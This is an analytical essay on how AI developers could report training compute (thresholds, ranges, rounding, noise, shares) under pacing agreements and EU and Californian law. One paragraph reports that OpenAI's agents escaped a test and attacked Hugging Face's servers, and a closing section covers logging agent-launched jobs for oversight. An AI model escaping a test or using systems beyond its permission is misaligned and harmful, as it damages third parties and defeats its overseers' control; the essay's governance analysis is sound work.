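The reader's starting beliefs are invented, although the log scale has some support. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolated from models released between 2017 and 2023. Its median forecast for 2026 was 7 new models within half an order of magnitude of the largest, 15 within one and 22 within one and a half. Each further half-order adds seven or eight models, so the forecast is roughly evenly spread on a log scale.

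The range's end points are less certain. Kumar and Manning also forecast that, by the end of 2026, 77 models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, 24 would have passed 10²⁶ and 2 would have passed 10²⁷. On those counts, only 29% of the models in the example's range would be in its upper half, and the starting chance of a breach would drop to about 9%. But the counts include older models and smaller developers, so they are a poor guide to the largest runs. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's delayed run is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the range. Extending the range to 10²⁸ would raise the starting chance to 43%. With q at 0.1, a "below" report would reduce a 9% starting chance to about 1% and a 43% chance to about 7%.

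The average number of bits leaked can understate the risk to a secret's owner. Mestel describes an objection by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. A system that reveals an entire secret one time in eight, and nothing otherwise, leaks only an eighth of the secret on average, but its owner would hardly consider it safe. Smith instead measures how much the leak improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. By that measure, a yes/no report in the running example leaks 1 bit wherever the threshold is set, because it doubles a rival's average chance of guessing the figure.

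Some bits also have more commercial value than others. Researchers account for this with a gain function, which *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines as a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of guess and secret. Suppose a rival cares only about whether C trained its model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, because that would mean C had found a method that needs much less compute. Without a report, the rival guesses right half the time. A report at the limit raises this to 65%, and a report at 10²⁶ raises it to 100%. The second report leaks 1.6 times as many bits as the first, but it raises the rival's accuracy by more than three times as much.

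A developer often can't know what its rivals most want to find out, but Mestel sets out a limit that holds whatever the gain function. A report with a fixed set of possible answers can multiply a rival's expected gain by at most the number of those answers. The ceiling is 2 for a yes/no report, 4 for the range report and 23 for the figure accurate to 10%. A similar ceiling applies to the rival's chance of guessing a related secret, such as the parameter count.

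## Reporting only whether a threshold was crossed

A threshold report answers a yes-or-no question about compute, such as whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Laws in Europe and the United States already require developers to classify their models this way, and in December 2026 Anthropic voluntarily gave such an answer about its own models. How much readers can conclude from the answer depends on where the threshold is set, what it applies to, when the developer must answer and whether the threshold changes.

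### Choosing the question

A threshold used to check a promise should be set at the promised limit, because a lower one can make developers that kept the promise look as if they broke it, as happened in the running example. The parties also need to set the threshold in advance, because a developer that already knows its totals can always choose one above them.

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whether it applies to a single run or to a year's total compute. Suppose that developer A's largest run took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that it spent another 9 × 10²⁶ during the year on experiments, synthetic data and smaller models. If A doubles that other work next year and its largest run stays the same size, its total rises from 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 2.1 × 10²⁷, but it still reports being below the single-run threshold. A threshold on the yearly total could reveal the increase. Westover and Sheffield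 favour restricting all the compute that a company uses to improve capabilities, which requires a rule for sorting its activities. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to spend their remaining compute on safety research.

A threshold for single runs also needs a definition of a run, because developers often go back to a finished model and train it further. If A adds 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to its largest model in spring and 10²⁶ in autumn, each addition is far below the threshold, but the model's total rises to 5.5 × 10²⁶. The threshold should therefore apply to all the compute used to train a model, from its first run onward. Developers can also evade any threshold by dividing or relabelling their work, and a yes-or-no answer gives outsiders little evidence of this.

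The timing of the report affects both assurance and leakage. If developers report at the planning stage, others have time to object, but rivals learn that a large run is coming, and the answer is only an estimate. A report at the moment of crossing can use a count of operations already performed, but its date leaks information. Suppose rivals know that a developer began a run on 1 March, and it reports crossing 10²⁶ on 21 March. It has averaged

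10²⁶ / (20 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At 40% utilisation, that takes about 146,000 H100s. The developer has given only a yes-or-no answer, but its rivals now know roughly how large its cluster is. Reporting only the quarter in which the run crossed the threshold would make this estimate less precise.

Reporting after release reveals the least about a company's current plans, but by then it is too late to stop the training run. A model that the company uses internally and never sells doesn't trigger a report.

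### Anthropic's statement

Sam McCandlish's statement of 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP left out important details. It gave no totals for individual models and didn't name those above the threshold. It was later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but the rest of the counting method is unknown.

If Anthropic released twelve models in the year, "most" means that up to five of them could have used more than 10²⁶, by any amount. A reader who had thought each model equally likely to be above or below the line should now put the chance that a randomly chosen one is above it at no more than 42%, a small change from 50%. The models above the line are also by definition the largest, which a pacing agreement would most need to check.

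Readers began guessing at once which models those were. In the thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov suggested that the models below the threshold were Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If Nesov is right, the statement gives no assurance about Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

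It also does not cover models that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's own charts from the same day include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was the most capable one in use inside the company, so it matters more to a promise about slowing development than any model on sale.

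Some of the answers could also depend on the counting method, which is not specified. Nesov suspected that Opus 4.8 might have been trained partly by distillation from a larger Mythos model. The proposed counting rules differ on whether to include the compute used to train the teacher, and including it could push the student's total past 10²⁶.

McCandlish acknowledged that publishing had a competitive downside but, IT之家 reports, thought the issue too important to keep the information secret. The statement also works as advertising for Anthropic, since McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers, while conceding that it couldn't see their figures.

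Anthropic could have offered more assurance and leaked less by using a higher threshold and covering every model. It might have said that each model it trained in 2026, released or not, used less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning and the training of any teacher model. For the reader in the running example, that statement leaks less than a quarter as much about a model as "below 10²⁶" does. We don't know whether it would have been true. McCandlish was making a point about regulation, though, and 10²⁶ was the natural threshold for that because American laws use it.

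### What the laws make developers report

| Law | Line | Who must hear what, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | The Commission, within two weeks of the developer reaching the line or learning that it will | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The public, through a report on the model at release; the state, within 15 days of a serious safety incident | In effect since January 2026 |
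| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The state, within 72 hours of a safety incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The federal government, about planned and current training | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report only whether a model crossed a compute threshold. Developers are supposed to estimate compute before a large pretraining run, so the Commission may learn of a model before training starts. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The list shows the public roughly which models crossed the threshold, but the Commission can add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong on the list.

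California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose a compute figure. Each developer determines for itself whether a model used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and if it did, the developer has certain duties, including publishing a safety report. Outsiders can't reliably tell from the presence or absence of a report whether a model crossed the threshold. A company may choose to publish one for a smaller model, and if it publishes none, the model may be below the threshold or the company may be breaking the law.

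Legislators also removed some checks that could have made the developer's private answer more trustworthy. To meet objections, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The bill kept protections for employees who report certain risks or violations. A false claim to be below the threshold could therefore still be exposed, but only if someone inside the company knew the true total and was willing to report it.

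According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI laws, New York has a shorter reporting deadline, and American bills often set a high compute threshold. Illinois has since passed its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The revoked executive order applied earlier than these state laws, because it covered training that companies were still planning. It also required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A hardware threshold gives earlier warning than a threshold on finished training, but it also includes clusters that only serve customers.

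In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold. This may be right, but "reporting threshold" could also refer to how serious an incident has to be. If the compute threshold was the reason, the case shows the danger of using the same number to pick out models for closer attention and to decide which accidents the state hears about.

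California may come to rely less on the compute threshold. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during training and at release.

### Stopping just short

Any threshold that triggers duties or penalties gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid California's duties for that model by cutting the run to 0.99 × 10²⁶. With 6% less compute, the model would be almost as capable and no safer.

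The parties to a pacing agreement want developers to stop below the limit, but when developers do, a report of "below" becomes harder to interpret. In the running example, the reader gives each developer a 15% chance of going over 5 × 10²⁶ without an agreement. Suppose the agreement makes every developer that would have gone over stop just under the limit. The share within 10% of the limit then rises from about 3% of the developers below it to 17% of all developers. An honest undercount of 10% would be enough to hide a breach by any developer in that group.

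Such a breach would be small, since the true total could be no more than about 5.5 × 10²⁶. It should worry the other parties much less than a secret run of 10²⁷. They can allow for it by setting the reporting line at 4.5 × 10²⁶ when the level they care about is 5 × 10²⁶. Agreeing on a counting rule helps more, because the proposed rules can differ by far more than 10%.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have limited its training runs to stay under the 10²⁶ threshold in American law. If it had, most of its totals should lie just below that number, but McCandlish said that many were considerably lower. Better training methods explain the low totals more easily, but they create a bigger problem for the threshold than deliberate avoidance would.

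### When better algorithms make the same line weaker

A compute limit is useful for pacing only while stronger models need more compute. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations, weakens that link. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run at the limit T can after t years match a model that would have needed

T × gᵗ

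operations when the parties signed the agreement.

Estimates of g vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) starts from Ho and colleagues' finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, and including training after pretraining, it estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on a line fitted through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

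| Yearly efficiency gain | What a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP matches after one year | Time until a model needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | 8 × 10²⁷ | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3 × 10²⁸ | 7 months |

The higher rates describe how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that someone has already reached. Some of that speed probably comes from training on the outputs of stronger models, which doesn't help a developer that is already in the lead. The small experiments by Patel and Han imply a much slower rate, a little under twofold a year if their gains from data and from model design multiply. But even the threefold rate is enough to undermine a fixed limit within a few years. Developer D used 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years at that rate, the same compute could train a model that would have needed 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement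 began. D could then train a model of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent, stay well under the limit, and truthfully report "below".

Jared Kaplan argues, as 机器之心 reports, that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now a poor guide to how capable a model is. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even without limiting the pace of its research. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

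McCandlish's statement supports the first part of this argument, at least for models just behind Anthropic's largest, and so does OpenAI's release of GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI focusing on later training, which for a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long or left too little compute for experiments. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A developer may find a better method that lets it use less compute for one generation, then apply that method to a larger run. Kaplan's forecast requires developers to stay at the frontier without making that larger run, which a competitor with more chips would have a strong reason to make.

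Kaplan's point about research also affects whether a threshold should apply to one run or to a year's total compute. If progress comes from experiments, a threshold on single runs misses the compute that produces it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise warns that algorithmic progress may make it impossible for governments to monitor all the compute that matters, but notes that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms. A threshold on the yearly total for research and training would therefore stay useful for longer, though it would still become less useful as methods improved, and it would be harder to define and check.

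Readers of McCandlish's statement drew a similar conclusion about secret projects. One commenter, backslashN, cited Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement that would allow algorithmic advances to be published because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

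Nesov's estimates are somewhat more reassuring. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the methods discovered in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, an equally strong model would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP, and one as strong as Fable 5.2 would need more. Both inputs are guesses. Even if they are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would only just cover a new model as strong as Fable 5.0, and after another year of progress such a model would need much less than that.

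### Lowering the line and keeping it as a filter

Anthropic's answer is to lower the threshold. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because more of its models would be regulated. This makes the proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors. It also seems unlikely to be a way to impose costs on start-ups, since it is aimed at large developers.

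Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would offset about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, but only seven to ten months at MIRI's rates. It would also give regulators about three times as many models to consider, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, compared with 29,000 for 10²⁶, and far more organisations can afford the smaller number.

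A threshold as low as 10²⁵ would be almost useless for checking whether a leading developer had kept a promise to stay below 5 × 10²⁶. Everyone already assumes that its largest models are above 10²⁵, and confirming this doesn't show whether they stayed under the higher limit. The low threshold is more useful to a regulator deciding which models to examine, because few dangerous models fall below it and developers reveal very little by reporting that they crossed it.

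The best remaining case for compute thresholds is that a low threshold can identify models before there is anything to test, and test results can later decide which of them need stricter rules. This is close to what Heim and Koessler originally proposed. A dangerous model below the threshold may escape examination altogether, which is much worse than requiring some paperwork and a round of testing from the developer of a harmless model above it. McCandlish wanted regulation to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

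Someone must also have the power to update the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without passing a new law. In California, the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the law's definitions by regulation. A state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but the threshold remains in the statute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may eventually pose serious risks and require further legislation. If efficiency triples each year and that legislation takes two years, a model that needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start will need only 10²⁶ FLOP when the new threshold takes effect.

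## Reporting a range or a rounded figure

A range report gives the fixed interval that a compute figure falls in, so one report can show which of several thresholds the figure exceeds. If the boundaries between ranges are 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a reader can tell whether a model is above the EU's threshold, California's, and the limit that the four developers in the running example agreed on. Rivals also learn more than they would from a single yes or no, and how much more depends largely on where the boundaries are.

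### Building the ranges

The usual starting point is equal steps on a log scale, so that each edge is the same multiple of the one below it. With n ranges per order of magnitude and a lowest edge E, edge number k is at

E × 10^(k/n)

Splitting each order of magnitude into two ranges, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, gives edges at 10²⁵, 3.2 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Ranges of equal width in FLOP would work badly. If every range were 10²⁶ wide, all models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would share one range, although their compute can differ by a factor of ten. Models between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ would fall into five different ranges, although they differ by a factor of two at most.

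Equal log steps are still unfair to developer C. Its 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls in the range from 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and 60% of that range, on the log scale, is above the agreed limit, so a reader should put the chance of a breach at 60%. Moving the range's lower edge up to the limit, 5 × 10²⁶, clears C, which then shares the range below with A and B. This reveals no more on average (expected leakage falls slightly, from 2 bits to 1.94), and rivals can no longer tell that C's run was larger than A's. Adding an edge at 5 × 10²⁶ while keeping the one at 3.2 × 10²⁶ would also clear C, but it would tell rivals C's total to within a factor of 1.6.

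Dividing the figures above the limit into more ranges reveals nothing more about developers that keep to the limit, because their figures fall below it. The extra ranges help the other parties distinguish a run of 5.5 × 10²⁶ from one of 5 × 10²⁷, to which they would respond very differently. A scheme for checking a promise to keep to the limit should therefore have wide ranges below the limit and narrow ones above it, even if no developer ever reports a figure in the upper ranges.

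Governments already use ranges for chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that could also serve as weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant declares its yearly output of each such chemical in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. The 200-tonne boundary matches the threshold for inspection, but that threshold applies to a site's combined output of these chemicals. A plant making 150 tonnes each of two chemicals would therefore be in the lowest range for both and still be open to inspection. The treaty's secretariat receives the ranges, but the list of sites it gives other governments on request names the chemicals without their ranges.

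### Who sees what on the EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can do this with its *Model Documentation Form*. They record some facts on the form more than once, with different precision for different readers. These readers are national authorities, firms that build products on the model, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission.

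| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures, e.g. 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | One of eight ranges, from 1–500 million to over 1 trillion | The same range |
| Size of training data | At least two significant figures, e.g. 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | At least one significant figure, e.g. 3 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, each to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months | Nothing |
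| Training compute | At least two significant figures, e.g. 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Order of magnitude, e.g. 10²⁴ | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures, in megawatt-hours | The same figure | Nothing |

Under Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, a developer gives officials an item from the form only when the AI Office asks for it, on its own initiative or for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is "strictly necessary", and officials must keep the answer confidential. Developers must offer downstream firms the version meant for them without waiting for a request.

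A developer also needs to have the documentation ready only when it puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company needs no form. An official who already suspects a breach could use the form to get a fairly exact figure, but no one would first learn of a breach from it.

National authorities get compute "recorded up to its order of magnitude", which is ambiguous. C could drop the leading digit from 4 × 10²⁶ and write 10²⁶, or round to the nearest power of ten on a log scale and write 10²⁷. Dropping the digit is better because each figure then covers a range that starts and ends at a power of ten, where the legal thresholds are. With rounding, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear as 10²⁵, as if it had reached the EU's threshold. Neither method suits the four developers' agreement. If they drop the digit, A, B and C all write 10²⁶, and a reader should put the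 chance of a breach at 30% for each.

National authorities can use the energy figure to narrow the range given by the coarse compute figure. The hypothetical model's pretraining and reinforcement learning took 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, training would have used about 1.2 × 10⁵ megawatt-hours, a number the authorities could see to two significant figures. An official who can guess the energy per operation to within 25% could then estimate the total at between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with a tenfold range from the compute entry alone.

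The parameter ranges differ in width. The range from 500 million to 5 billion spans a factor of ten, while the range from 50 to 100 billion spans only a factor of two, so a developer with a 60-billion-parameter model reveals its model's size more precisely than a developer with a 2-billion-parameter model. The form also protects developers by asking for total parameters rather than the active parameters used in the formula 6 × P × D.

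### Digits and accuracy

A figure reported to two significant digits can look more accurate than the developer's estimate is. The European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so if a developer reports 2.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

An error that size also makes ranges unreliable. If each range is half an order of magnitude wide and figures are spread evenly on a log scale, more than half of all estimates are close enough to an edge that the true figure could be on the other side. C's estimate is 4 × 10²⁶, but its true figure could be 5.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. Asking developers to choose the higher range when in doubt would make C look guilty again.

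It would be better to require more accuracy once a run is finished, when the developer no longer has to predict anything. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments keep confidential registers of the most advanced models. Developers would report training compute and total parameters to within 10% of what an independent assessor would find, and training tokens to within 5%. With a 10% margin, C's true figure could be no higher than about 4.4 × 10²⁶, so its range report would be reliable. Developers could measure compute this accurately and still publish only a range or a rounded figure.

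### The public's version

The EU requires developers to publish a range for the amount of training data they used, but not for compute. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer must publish a summary by the time a model goes on sale in the EU. For text, the developer selects one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For images, the cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video, they are 10,000 and 1 million hours each. The Commission calls these "three very broad ranges" and says the template has to balance transparency against the protection of trade secrets.

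The hypothetical model was pretrained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. The AI Office could obtain that number to two significant figures (3.0 × 10¹³) and a national authority to one (3 × 10¹³), while the public would see only "more than 10 trillion".

Most leading models are in that top range, which has no upper limit. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 entries filed up to July 2026. Six were in the top range for text, five in the middle and none at the bottom. Those six included xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Pretraining a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the hypothetical model's pretraining compute.

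A range this wide also hides growth. OpenAI ticked the top text range for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had the top range ticked for text, images, audio and video. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips. The amount of text may have hardly changed, since a developer can also use compute for a bigger model or reinforcement learning. But the summaries would look the same if it had grown tenfold. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is no more informative about size, with the top range ticked for text and images.

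The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and for them the sources of the data matter more than its size. Developers can also give a specific number. Maynard found one company, Bria, that wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" in the size field. But Bria's data fell in the template's middle size range, and the companies whose scale matters most to a pacing agreement have the least reason to volunteer more detail.

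Many summaries are also missing. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the research group AIAL, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but for which the group found none. The AI Office is investigating and has been able to fine companies over this since August 2026.

### Keeping the ranges current

In an earlier article, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard predicted growing pressure for finer ranges as more models passed 10 trillion tokens. The Commission has promised to review its template "where necessary", but has set no date or trigger. That would be too loose for compute, because at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, a developer moves up half an order of magnitude every ten months. A developer at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pass 10²⁷ in about eight months.

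One simple rule is to add a range at the top every year, whether or not anyone needs it. Adding one only when a developer asks would reveal that someone had reached it. Another rule is to split the top range once a quarter of all reports fall in it, but this could come too late, because a pacing agreement has to catch very large runs even when there are only a few.

Changing the existing edges is riskier. Suppose C first reported that its largest run was between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and later used the new edges to report the same run as between 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶. Anyone with both reports could work out that the run was between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶, a narrower range than either report gave. New edges should therefore apply only to new runs.

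### Rounding and random noise

A rounded figure also reports a range, though the range is easy to overlook. A developer that rounds to one significant figure and publishes 4 × 10²⁶ has stated that its total is between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶. That clears C, but rivals also learn a good deal more from it than from the half-order ranges (about 3.9 bits on average, if the developer always rounds up). The protection also varies with the leading digit. A published 2 covers 1.5 to 2.5, a factor of 1.7, while a published 9 covers 8.5 to 9.5, a factor of 1.1.

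Rounding to the nearest figure can also hide whether a training run exceeded a limit. If the limit is 5 × 10²⁶, a published figure of 5 × 10²⁶ could mean 4.6 × 10²⁶, which is allowed, or 5.4 × 10²⁶, which isn't. If developers always round up, they report the first as 5 × 10²⁶ and the second as 6 × 10²⁶, so readers can tell which one is over the limit.

Statistical agencies sometimes protect individual figures by adding random noise. A developer could multiply its total by a random factor between one half and two, drawn uniformly on a log scale, and publish the result. If C drew a factor of one, it would publish 4 × 10²⁶. Readers would know only that the true figure was between 2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶, and should put the chance of a breach at 34%. If C drew a factor of two, it would publish 8 × 10²⁶, and readers should put the chance at 76%. Although C kept its promise, only about one draw in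 six would rule out a breach.

Noise works much better for averages, because independent errors partly cancel. If s is the typical error in one report, the typical error in the average of n reports is

s / √n

If noise changes each reported figure by up to a factor of two, a single figure is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but the log-scale average of 100 figures is typically off by only 4%. A ministry could therefore use noisy figures to track how fast training runs are growing across a large industry while learning little about any one company. But a compliance check depends on one company's figure, and only a few developers train the largest models. The average of four developers' figures would typically be off by about 22%.

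The cancelling can also work against the developer. If the developer draws new noise for each report on the same model, a rival can average the reports, and after 16 of them the typical error is down to about 10%. To prevent this, the developer has to draw the noise once and reuse it. A developer that draws its own noise can also keep drawing until it likes the answer, so somebody else would have to draw it. Fixed ranges avoid both problems because they involve no random draw, and repeating an unchanged range reveals nothing new.

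### When a report changes range

But a change in the report can reveal a lot. Suppose D reports every quarter on its largest run so far, and rivals are confident that this can't grow by more than half in one quarter. If D's report moves from below 10²⁶ FLOP to between 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶, rivals can infer that its largest run is now between 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶, and that it passed 10²⁶ that quarter. D could later go from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶, a much bigger increase, without changing its report.

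Wider ranges make these jumps rarer, but each jump is just as revealing, because it always places the figure close to a known edge. Reporting less often helps more. If D reports once a year and rivals think its largest run could have grown fivefold in that time, they can infer from a jump only that the run falls in the new range. But a run over the limit could then go unreported for most of a year.

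## Reporting shares and trends instead of amounts

In a share report, the developer states what percentage of its compute went to each use but gives no amounts, not even the total. Readers can see the developer's priorities and, over several reports, whether they are changing. A developer can also show a trend without revealing amounts by plotting it in units that nobody outside the company can convert.

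Developer A's largest run took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP it used during the year. If A publishes only "25%", its rivals can't tell how large the run was, but outsiders also can't check whether it stayed under the agreed limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If A doubles both its largest run and its total compute next year, the run will take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and break the agreement, but A can still truthfully report 25%.

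A share can support a promise about how a company divides its compute, such as moving some from building stronger models to safety research or serving customers, but not a promise about the size of a training run.

### Anthropic's week in July

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Days later, on 17 September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI does itself, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason for including compute: it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so could matter a great deal in a future pacing effort.

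According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research. Counting only the research that AI itself carried out, the safety share in the same period was about 12%.

If Anthropic used the same definitions for both percentages, they imply that AI-driven work took no more than about half of its research compute. Let x be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven work. The safety part of that work is 0.12x, which can't exceed the 0.06 that went to safety overall, so x is at most 0.5.

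Anthropic described the shares as conservative. It did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share is a poor measure of overall effort. It called the measures prototypes and said that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent verification.

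Both exclusions make Anthropic look less devoted to safety, which is some reason to believe the 6%. The remark about effort is also fair, since a safety team could double its staff and barely change the share. So readers can't tell from the percentage whether Anthropic is doing enough safety work, or even whether it is doing more than a competitor that reports 3%.

A single week may also be unrepresentative, because the share depends on what else is running. Suppose a company uses a constant 6,000 chips for safety research and 54,000 for other research all year, and a large training run occupies another 40,000 for three months. Safety gets 6% of research compute during the run and 10% for the rest of the year. A company that chooses its week after seeing the numbers can choose a flattering one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but reporting on a fixed schedule, or for a week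 that an outsider picks at random, would remove the doubt.

The snapshot has only one data point for compute, so it can't show a trend, but Anthropic's automation figure can. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To estimate this, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An outside grader might have graded the tasks differently, but only a very large disagreement could explain the rise. The percentages show that AI is quickly taking over the work, but not how much work there is.

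### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants companies to report their compute shares regularly and have someone check them. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the general case for them, and Dean and Larsen set out how they would work.

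Each company would keep a database of everything that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would include the chip type, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, tokens, whether the data feeds into training, and the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep it |
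| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript where the company may keep it, and the jobs that the monitor watches |

The links between jobs are important because an AI agent can start experiments on its own. Without these links, a company could log an agent's conversation as ordinary office use and overlook the thousand chips the agent then used.

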